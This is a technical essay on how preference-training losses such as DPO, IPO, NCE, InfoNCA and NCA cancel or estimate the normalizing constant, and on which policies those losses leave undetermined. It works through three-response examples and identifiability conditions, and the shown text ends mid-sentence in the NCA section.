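# What preference and distribution-matching losses lose when they cancel the normalizing constant

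## The normalizing constant and the ways of avoiding it

Dividing a set of positive scores by their normalizing constant turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The constant is often called the partition function and written Z. For most models of text or images, Z is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over every possible text or image, so researchers have spent decades finding losses that don't require it. Developers now use several of these losses for alignment, the stage at which they adjust a trained model to human preferences or some other measure of quality. Avoiding Z saves a great deal of computation, but it can also remove information from the loss. Training may then minimize the loss while leaving something the developers care about undetermined.

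### A model with three outcomes

Suppose a model gives the outcomes A, B and C the scores 6, 3 and 1. These are not yet probabilities, since they sum to 10. A model of this kind, which gives each outcome a positive score without making the scores sum to one, is an unnormalized model. Here Z = 10, and dividing by it gives the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In general, for a score $s(y)$,

$$p(y) = \frac{s(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} s(y').$$

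Multiplying all three scores by seven makes Z 70 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing two outcomes doesn't require Z either, since A is twice as probable as B simply because its score is twice as large. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write the score as $\exp(-E(y))$, where the "energy" E is low for plausible outcomes, which is why unnormalized models are also called energy-based models.

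The normalizing constant Z is easy to compute when it is a sum of three numbers. For a continuous outcome the sum becomes an integral, and *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) notes that four or five dimensions are often too many for deterministic numerical integration. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions. Text is discrete, but the sum is no easier to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of texts exactly 100 tokens long has 470 digits. Z also depends on the model's parameters, so it changes whenever training updates them, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out. It would therefore have to be recomputed at every step.

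One might hope to leave Z out and train on the scores alone. Gutmann and colleagues use a bell curve to show why this fails. The unnormalized Gaussian score $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ has the constant $Z(\sigma) = \sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$, so the log-likelihood of n data points is

$$-\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) \; - \; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2 .$$

The first term, which comes from Z, falls as σ grows, while the second, which comes from the scores, rises. Together they make the best σ equal to the spread of the data. Without the first term, the best σ would be infinite, whatever the data. Approximating Z is less risky, but an error in the approximation can shift the optimum.

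What Z supplies, more generally, is competition between outcomes. Maximum-likelihood training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \log s_\theta(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log s_\theta(y')\big].$$

The first term raises the score of the observed outcome. The second comes from log Z and lowers the scores of outcomes the model would currently produce. Computing the second term requires samples from the model at every step, and Dai and Du explain that this is why maximum likelihood is computationally demanding. A loss that avoids Z must lower those scores some other way or not lower them at all.

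### Why a language model's probabilities still sum to one

Language models avoid the large sum by producing text one token at a time. At each step, a softmax turns the scores of the possible next tokens into probabilities, which requires a sum over only the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) states that normalizing each step is enough to normalize the distribution over whole sequences. For this to hold, the vocabulary must include an end-of-sequence symbol, as it does in the formal treatment in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), and generation must eventually stop.

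A language model's probabilities sum to one whatever preference loss it is trained with, so making one response more probable lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. The important question about a loss that cancels Z is whether it determines a single normalized distribution and, if so, which one.

Z returns in alignment because the distribution that alignment aims at has an unnormalized formula.

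### The target of preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual course of preference training. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. A policy is a distribution over responses y to a prompt x, and the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which alignment training starts from and stays close to. The model then produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer.

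To turn these choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model. In the account of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a latent strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

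where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a difference of log 4, about 1.39, means odds of four to one. This too is a normalized model with a constant in the denominator, but over two outcomes, so the constant has only two terms. Developers fit the reward by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference of rewards enters, so adding the same amount f(x) to every reward for a prompt changes no preference probability, a long-known under-specification that Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma.

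With a reward in hand, the developers look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β > 0 sets the price of moving away. The solution is

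$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A short derivation appears in *EXACT* (2026). Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta + \lambda = 0.$$

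When we solve for π(y|x), everything that does not depend on y combines into one factor, which must equal 1/Z(x) to satisfy the normalization condition. The objective is strictly concave, so the maximizer is unique.

Let A, B and C be three responses to a prompt, with the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from before. Give them the rewards 0, log 2 and log 4, and set β = 1. The exponentiated rewards are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to Z(x) = 1.6. The optimal policy therefore gives A and B probability 0.375 each and C 0.25. C has the highest reward but the lowest probability, because the reference policy made it improbable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reward can raise the probability of a response whose reference probability is zero.

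Z(x) is the mean of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so in principle it could be estimated from samples. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that if rewards followed a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would need roughly 10⁴⁰ samples. The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that, at this β, Z(x) depends almost wholly on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean reward, and no sample of feasible size would contain one.

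A loss that cancels Z(x) also discards information about the prompt. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, $Z(x) = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$, where p is the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct, so Z(x) is larger for easier prompts.

Some methods can ignore Z(x) at no cost. For any policy π, the objective above equals

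$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

an identity that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, includes in a lemma. The first term does not involve π. Reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy and climbs the objective therefore heads for π* without anyone knowing the constant. The trouble begins with methods that fit the formula for π* directly, often on a fixed set of responses. Taking logarithms of that formula gives

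$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

Replacing π* with the trained policy on the left side gives the implicit reward. For each prompt, the implicit reward equals the true reward plus an unknown constant that is the same for all responses. In the three-response example, the implicit rewards are −0.47, 0.22 and 0.92, each lower than the true reward by log 1.6.

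### Four devices

Dai and Du observe that methods for learning energy-based models differ mainly in how they avoid or approximate Z. The same is true of the alignment losses that fit this line.

One way to avoid computing the constant is to subtract it. Taking the difference between the equations for two responses to the same prompt cancels β log Z(x), which is how direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains on preference pairs. Another way is to absorb the constant, by making log Z an extra parameter or letting the scoring function take it up, as in noise-contrastive estimation. According to *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021), this method yields the constant as a by-product of training. A third way is to differentiate the log-density with respect to the outcome. Because log Z is the same for every outcome, it vanishes from the gradient,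 but the constant then becomes "fundamentally unidentifiable" (*Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models*, 2024). The constant can also be estimated, either from the rewards in the training set, as in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), or with a second network trained to predict β log Z(x).

A cruder form of estimation is to fix the intercept in advance. Zhang shows that two preference-training methods, SPPO and GPO, do this in practice, SPPO with the value 1/2 and GPO with zero. If the intercept is c instead of β log Z(x), the probabilities that satisfy the equation for every response sum to $Z(x)\,e^{-c/\beta}$, which equals one only when c is right. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so with the wrong c it cannot satisfy all the equations together, and training on all possible responses produces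 a compromise among them.

### Identifiability, reward calibration and coverage

A distribution is identifiable from a given kind of data if, with unlimited data of that kind, it would be the only minimizer of the loss. Suppose every comparison in the example is between A and B. A loss on those comparisons determines only the ratio of A to B, so the policies (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) both minimize it, even though the second gives 90% of the probability to the third response, which no one has judged.

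Preferences never determine the reward completely, because any amount f(x) can be added to it without changing them. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that all rewards differing by such an amount lead to the same optimal policy, so a developer who wants only the policy loses nothing from this ambiguity.

A reward is calibrated if its absolute level means the same thing from one prompt to the next. (Forecasters use "calibration" differently, for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.) A reward model might give a poor answer to an easy question a 3 and an excellent answer to a hard question a 1, and still rank the answers to each question correctly. That is good enough for choosing the better of two answers to one question, but not for pooling answers to thousands of questions and keeping the highest-scoring ones. *Poolwise* (2026) examines the pooled case, testing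 whether evaluation within prompts predicts the quality of what a reward model selects across them. Implicit rewards are susceptible to this problem by construction. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example multiplies Z(x) by about 148 but leaves the implicit rewards unchanged.

Coverage is the extent to which the training data includes the responses that the trained policy could produce. A dataset that contains A and B but not C has poor coverage if the policy can still generate C. Zhang shows that a squared loss on the line above, with the correct intercept, is zero exactly when the policy equals π*, provided that the training distribution gives some weight to every possible response and the model is flexible enough to represent π*. The number of possible texts has hundreds of digits, so no dataset comes close to covering every response.

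Poor coverage also hides a wrong constant. Suppose we fit the line to A and B alone. With the correct intercept, log 1.6, the loss is zero when A and B each have probability 0.375, which leaves 0.25 for C. With the intercept log 2, the loss is zero when A and B each have probability 0.3, which leaves 0.4 for C. Both policies fit the data perfectly, and both sum to one because the probability of C, which is missing from the data, absorbs the entire error in the constant.

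## How DPO subtracts the constant, and what its loss leaves undetermined

### From the preference model to the loss

Let $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a policy π to the reference policy. The implicit reward of a policy is β times this log-ratio, and for the optimal policy it differs from the true reward by β log Z(x):

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

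Nobody knows Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] - \big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2) + \beta\log Z(x)\big].$$

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. With different prompts, a difference of two unknown constants would remain. Putting what is left into the Bradley–Terry model gives

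$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and fits it by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

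Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best remaining response. In the probability of each choice, $Z(x)^\beta$ is a factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, so it cancels.

Other preference losses apply a different function to the same difference of log-ratios. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists two of them alongside DPO: SLiC, which uses a hinge, and IPO (identity preference optimization), which uses a square. All three losses stay the same when the policy changes in a way that doesn't affect this difference.

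### Two constants

Suppose the responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and true rewards 0, log 4 and 0, with β = 1. People prefer B to A 80% of the time and would split evenly between A and C. The normalizing constant is 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.9, and the optimal policy is about (0.211, 0.632, 0.158).

One constant that DPO loses is the per-prompt offset f(x), which a developer who wants only the policy doesn't need. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, among all the rewards that differ by such an offset, the implicit reward is the one whose normalizing constant equals 1. Here, subtracting log 1.9 from each reward gives implicit rewards of −0.642, 0.744 and −0.642.

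Their proof that only one such reward exists is short. Suppose two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then

$$\pi'(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}\quad\text{for every response } y.$$

Summing over all responses gives 1 on the left and $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ on the right, so f(x) must be zero.

The argument depends on multiplying the probability of every response by the same factor. Suppose instead that we multiply only the probabilities of the responses people compared by a factor M, and adjust the others so that the sum is still one. The policy is still normalized, and the loss doesn't change, because multiplying $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ by M adds log M to both logarithms, and the subtraction removes it. M is the second constant, and losing it does affect the policy.

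Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) made this observation in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a preprint first posted in December 2023, the year DPO appeared. They called the optimum "undefined when there are not enough constraints" and added that this is almost always the case. They made the same criticism of IPO, which keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value but does not keep either probability near its own reference value.

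The two constants are easy to confuse because both enter Z. In the example, comparing A with B determines that B's reward exceeds A's by log 4. If we set A's reward to zero and call C's unknown reward c, then

$$Z = 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.3\,e^{c} = 1.6 + 0.3\,e^{c}.$$

Adding f to every reward multiplies Z by $e^f$ and leaves every probability unchanged. Raising c alone also increases Z, but it lowers the combined probability of A and B, which is 1.6/Z. Comparisons of A with B contain no information about c.

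### One comparison among three responses

Suppose, then, that people compare only A and B, many times, and choose B in 80% of cases. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by log 4, so that

$$\frac{\pi(B)/0.3}{\pi(A)/0.4} = 4, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \pi(B) = 3\,\pi(A).$$

Every policy of the form (m/4, 3m/4, 1−m) satisfies this. Each has a loss of −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the lowest possible when the labels split 80 to 20.

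| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss on A vs B | Predicted rate at which B beats A | Predicted rate at which C beats A | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.211, 0.632, 0.158) | 0.500 | 80% | 50% | 0.234 |
| (0.175, 0.525, 0.300) | 0.500 | 80% | 70% | 0.149 |
| (0.025, 0.075, 0.900) | 0.500 | 80% | 98% | 0.815 |

Each row is the exact optimal policy for some reward that agrees with the data. The third would be correct if people chose C over A 98% of the time, but the data don't include that comparison. An explicit reward model trained on the same data would also lack this information, but it would still assign C a reward, and the KL-penalized objective would weigh that reward against the distance from the reference policy. The DPO loss contains no term for C. The parameter β is meant to set the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, yet it is 1 in all three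 rows, and the divergence in the third is more than five times that in the second.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. In its example, the reference policy gives the preferred response probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the labels favour the preferred response by ten to one. Any two probabilities in the ratio 20 to 1 then fit perfectly. The pair (0.4, 0.02) raises both responses above their reference values, and (0.001, 0.00005) lowers both. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which makes the ratio 5.) As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also notes, DPO requires only that the preferred response gain proportionally more, or lose proportionally less, than the rejected one.

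In practice, training ends at one policy, and which one depends largely on the optimizer. Suppose the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score θ per response. Then log π(B) − log π(A) = θ_B − θ_A, because the policy's own normalizing constant cancels as well. The gradient for θ_C is zero, and gradient descent raises θ_B by exactly as much as it lowers θ_A. Starting from the reference policy, it stops at unnormalized probabilities exp(θ) of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives the policy (0.182, 0.545, 0.273). The data do not determine the 27% for C. A language model is less predictable because its responses share parameters, so an update for A and B can move C in either direction. Both A and B may even become less probable, which is a form of likelihood displacement.

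### Which comparisons are enough

Now suppose people also compare A with C and split evenly. An even split means A and C have equal implicit rewards, so π(C)/0.3 = π(A)/0.4. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 : 3 : 0.75. Since they sum to one, they must be (0.211, 0.632, 0.158), which is the true optimum. The ratio of B to C is determined even though people never compared them directly, because both were compared with A.

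The same reasoning gives the general condition, assuming that the loss has the true preference rates and that they all lie strictly between 0 and 1. In a graph with a line between any two responses that people have compared, each line determines the ratio of those responses' probabilities, and a path of lines determines the ratio between its two ends. If the graph connects all the responses that have positive probability under the reference policy, every ratio is known, and the probabilities follow because they sum to 1. If these responses fall into k separate groups, the loss does not determine how the total probability is divided among the groups, and k − 1 numbers remain free.

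An appendix to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves when DPO has a unique solution, assuming the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. If that distribution gives every response some probability, all pairs eventually occur, and under Bradley–Terry preferences the optimal policy is DPO's only solution. If it misses some responses, there are infinitely many solutions. Given any solution, we can construct another by multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled responses by any single factor between 0 and 1 and distributing the remaining probability over the unsampled ones in any way.

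Subtracting the constant is therefore only one reason DPO's loss does not fully determine the policy. Richemond and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the constant as a separate function, learned alongside the policy from rewards for single responses. To prove that this loss has a unique optimum, they still assume that the data can contain every response the reference policy can produce.

If a prompt has N possible responses and only one pair has been compared, the responses form N − 1 groups, which leaves N − 2 free numbers. For text, N has hundreds of digits. Something other than the comparisons must determine the probabilities of the other responses.

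Some methods deliberately supply what the DPO loss leaves undetermined. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it by splitting the DPO loss into two terms. One raises or lowers the log-probability of each response according to how often people prefer it. The other penalizes differences in implicit reward between pairs of responses and requires no labels. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the labelled pairs, where it too depends only on differences. Guo and colleagues compute it over all responses and show that, when an optimum exists, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same for every unlabelled response. This result in effect assumes that an unlabelled response would win half its comparisons on average. To keep the computation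 feasible, they merge all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

Asadi and colleagues instead add a constraint on the compared pair. One version holds the sum of the two log-probabilities at its reference value, which in the A/B/C example requires π(A)π(B) = 0.12 and gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Their general formula also permits holding the sum of the probabilities themselves at 0.7, which gives (0.175, 0.525, 0.3). Each constraint yields a single policy, but neither gives the true share of C, 0.158, because that share depends on how people would judge C. The constraints do prevent both probabilities from collapsing toward zero.

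### One label per pair

Estimating the 80% preference rate in the example took many judgements of the same two responses. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets contain two responses per prompt and a single label. The recorded preference rate is then 100%, even if another judge would have disagreed.

With such a hard label in favour of B, the loss in the example becomes

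$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(0.75\,\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right).$$

The loss is positive for any policy that gives A some probability, and it approaches zero as the ratio of A's probability to B's approaches zero. A softmax can never make that ratio exactly zero, so no finite scores are optimal. The parameter β only changes how fast the loss falls.

The size of π(B) hardly matters to the loss. With β = 1, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 has a loss of about 0.0076. A policy that gives A one in a million, B one in a thousand and C nearly all the rest has a loss of about 0.00075, ten times lower, even though it almost never produces B, the response people preferred. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that a rejected response with a probability close to zero brings the loss to its minimum, whatever the probability of the preferred response.

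*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair, assuming a model with a separate parameter for each response. The global optima include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data. Fisch and colleagues compare this to overfitting, except that, unusually, the model may learn to avoid the good examples it was trained on. Giving each response its own parameter is unrealistic, but they argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it seems, since models have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

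Statisticians knew of the underlying difficulty long before language models. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that the estimated preference probabilities can reach 0 or 1, in which case no finite estimate of the strengths exists. They credit Ford with finding the exact condition for a unique finite estimate in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. A unique finite estimate exists exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

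This is stricter than requiring plain lines to connect the responses. A single label draws an arrow in only one direction, so a prompt with two responses and one label always fails. Three responses with one label per pair pass only if the judgements form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Repeating the label on a pair adds an arrow in the other direction only if the judges disagree. When the true preference rate is 80%, five independent judges are unanimous about a third of the time, which leaves the pair with an arrow in only one direction, as a single label would.

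Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO inherits the consistency of Bradley–Terry estimation "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution", citing Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). That paper assumes a connected comparison graph throughout and adds that connectedness alone does not guarantee that the estimate exists. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt is far from connected if each prompt is treated separately, so DPO relies on the network to carry information between prompts.

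With softer targets, the optimal ratio is finite. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the log-ratios, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that, for a simple class of policies, this turns training into a linear regression. Another method treats each label as slightly uncertain. Neither method determines the common multiplier. If IPO's target gap is log 4, its minimizers in the example are again all the policies (m/4, 3m/4, 1−m).

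With hard labels, the loss also doesn't determine where training stops. Hu and colleagues show that the minimizers for one-label data do not depend on the reference policy for any β. They attribute the reference policy's remaining influence in practice to early stopping, weight decay and similar limits. These limits can break the equivalence between DPO and the original KL-regularized objective, which assumes an unconstrained policy. Hu and colleagues tested this on a problem with three responses by adding the same penalty on the policy's size to both objectives. The two solutions agreed almost exactly without the penalty and moved further apart as the penalty grew.

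### Why the loss and the accuracy do not show it

Developers usually monitor a DPO run using its loss and its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Both depend only on the same difference of log-ratios, so neither distinguishes the three policies in the table above, which all have the lowest possible loss and agree with 80% of the judgements. A validation set of further comparisons between A and B doesn't distinguish them either.

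The gradient of the DPO loss has a weight that shrinks toward zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead of the rejected one, regardless of how probable either response is. Guo and colleagues observe that if both probabilities have fallen during training, the loss gives no incentive to raise them again.

Preference accuracy also has a weakness unrelated to the multiplier. Suppose the reference policy makes A nine times as probable as B. With β = 1 and B preferred 80% of the time, the optimal ratio of B to A is 4/9, so the fully trained policy still produces A more often, even though B has the higher implicit reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take such cases as proof that DPO and the KL-regularized objective differ. That conclusion seems too strong, because the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whichever response π* favours,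 and they acknowledge that the KL-regularized optimum favours the rejected response here too. But they are right to warn that the loss can fall throughout training while the policy continues to favour the response that people rejected.

The three policies can be distinguished by the log-probability of the preferred response alone, or by the KL divergence from the reference policy, which developers can estimate by sampling from the trained model. New judgements involving C would be even more informative. If people split evenly between A and C, the policy that gives C 90% probability has a loss of 1.96 nats on that comparison, against 0.69 for the true optimum.

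## Noise-contrastive estimation and the alignment losses built on it

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) treats the normalizing constant as another parameter to fit, whereas DPO removes it by subtraction. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) developed the method for unnormalized models in general. The alignment losses InfoNCA and NCA later adapted it to language models.

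### A classifier that finds the constant

NCE mixes the data with artificial samples from a known distribution, the noise, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Let $p_d$ be the density of the data, $p_n$ the density of the noise and ν the number of noise samples per data point. An outcome y from the mixture is then a data point with probability $p_d(y)/(p_d(y)+\nu p_n(y))$. Since $p_d$ is unknown, the classifier uses a model in its place, made of an unnormalized score s and a free number c:

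$$\log p_m(y) = \log s(y) + c, \qquad h(y) = \frac{p_m(y)}{p_m(y) + \nu\,p_n(y)}.$$

Training adjusts c and the parameters of s together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_d}\big[\log h(y)\big] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\big[\log(1-h(y))\big].$$

With enough data, c converges to −log Z.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have scores 6, 3 and 1. If the data follow the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is uniform with one noise sample per data point, then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.333), or 64%, of the A's in the mixture are data. With c = 0, the classifier would output 6/(6 + 0.333), or 95%, and the loss would penalize that overconfidence on every A that is noise. Only c = −log 10, which is −log Z, gives the right percentage for all three outcomes.

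Maximum likelihood can't fit c this way. Raising c raises the model's density at every data point, so the likelihood would grow without limit. In NCE, raising c also raises the classifier's output on the noise samples, which increases the loss on those samples.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the true density is the only optimum even when the search includes functions that don't integrate to one. The proof requires the noise density to be positive wherever the data density is. If noise never falls in some region, every sample there is data, and the classifier can keep improving by raising the score there indefinitely. Using more noise samples per data sample, a ratio written ν, also makes the estimate more accurate. For a normalized model with noise distributed like the data, the variance is twice that of maximum likelihood at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10.

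### One constant per prompt

An image model has one normalizing constant, but a language model has a different one, Z(x), for every prompt or context x. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) shows that this variation matters a great deal for one version of NCE and not at all for another. Let f(x,y) be the logarithm of the score, so that $p(y\mid x) = e^{f(x,y)}/Z(x)$. Both versions draw K negative samples from a noise distribution $p_N$ for each real output and use the corrected log-score $\bar f(x,y) = f(x,y) - \log p_N(y)$.

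The binary loss classifies each output separately, giving it the probability

$$\frac{e^{\bar f(x,y)-\gamma}}{e^{\bar f(x,y)-\gamma}+K}$$

of being real, with one fitted number γ for all inputs. The ranking loss puts the real output $y_0$ in a list with its K negatives and maximizes

$$\log \frac{e^{\bar f(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{\bar f(x,y_k)}}.$$

The ranking loss is consistent for any K ≥ 1, that is, it recovers the true conditional distribution as the data grow, provided the model can represent it. If we shuffle the list, then by Bayes' rule output k is the real one with probability proportional to $p(y_k\mid x)/p_N(y_k)$. When we substitute the true model for p, every term contains the same factor 1/Z(x), which cancels and leaves a softmax of the true corrected scores. The ranking loss is the cross-entropy between this softmax and the model's own, so it is lowest exactly when the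 two agree on every list that can occur. This agreement determines every difference f(x,y) − f(x,y′), and hence f up to an offset c(x), which normalization removes.

The binary loss requires a stronger assumption. It doesn't compare two outputs for the same input, so Z(x) doesn't cancel, and the single number γ has to replace log Z(x) at every input. This works only if the score is self-normalized, meaning that after subtracting γ, its exponentials sum to one for every x. With a vocabulary of V words and contexts of k words, that is $V^k$ conditions, far more than the number of parameters.

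Both results assume that $p_N$ gives every possible output nonzero probability. If an output never appeared as a negative, it would be the real one in every list that contained it, and minimizing either loss would raise its score without limit.

Ma and Collins give a counterexample with two equally common inputs, each with two possible outputs. The model uses one score, θ₁, for the first output of the first input and another, θ₂, for the other three combinations. The true values are 1 and 3, so Z is 4 for the first input and 6 for the second. The three combinations that share θ₂ have true probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. With uniform noise, the binary loss fits their average, 7/12, and fits the remaining probability, 1/4, exactly. The estimated ratio between the first input's two outputs is therefore 3/7 instead of 1/3, so the first output gets probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, and more data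 doesn't correct the error.

One fix is to use a separate constant for every context. Ma and Collins recount that Mnih and Teh tried this for language models in 2012, found so many constants hard to maintain, and set them all to zero, which worked well. This may be because a flexible network can learn scores that are approximately self-normalized. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, a small recurrent network reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 111.5 with maximum likelihood, 110.6 with the ranking loss and 104.8 with the binary loss. Ma and Collins take these results as a sign that the network could learn such scores. When they added a penalty on (log Z(x))² to the other two losses, both perplexities fell to 105.4. Maximum likelihood does not need self-normalized scores, so much of the binary loss's advantage probably came from regularization, which reduced overfitting.

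### InfoNCA and NCA

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) applies both versions to alignment. It uses the reference policy as the noise distribution and the reward-weighted optimal policy as the data distribution. No one can sample from the optimal policy, but the rewards show how much more probable it makes each response than the reference policy does. The dataset contains K responses to each prompt, each with a numerical reward $r_i$.

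Chen and colleagues use two temperatures. One, α, defines the target, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and the other, β, multiplies the log-ratio in the implicit reward, $u(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. With the weights $w_i = e^{r_i/\alpha}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(u_i) + \tfrac1K\log\sigma(-u_i)\Big].$$

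InfoNCA, the ranking loss, trains a model to identify which of K responses came from π* when the rest came from the reference policy. Z(x) cancels from the probabilities assigned to the K responses. The loss's optimum is $u = r/\alpha + C(x)$, where C(x) is an arbitrary function of x.

NCA is the binary loss. It takes one response at a time and asks whether it came from π* or from the reference policy. The right answer is σ(r/α − log Z(x)), which contains the constant, and the optimum has no freedom left:

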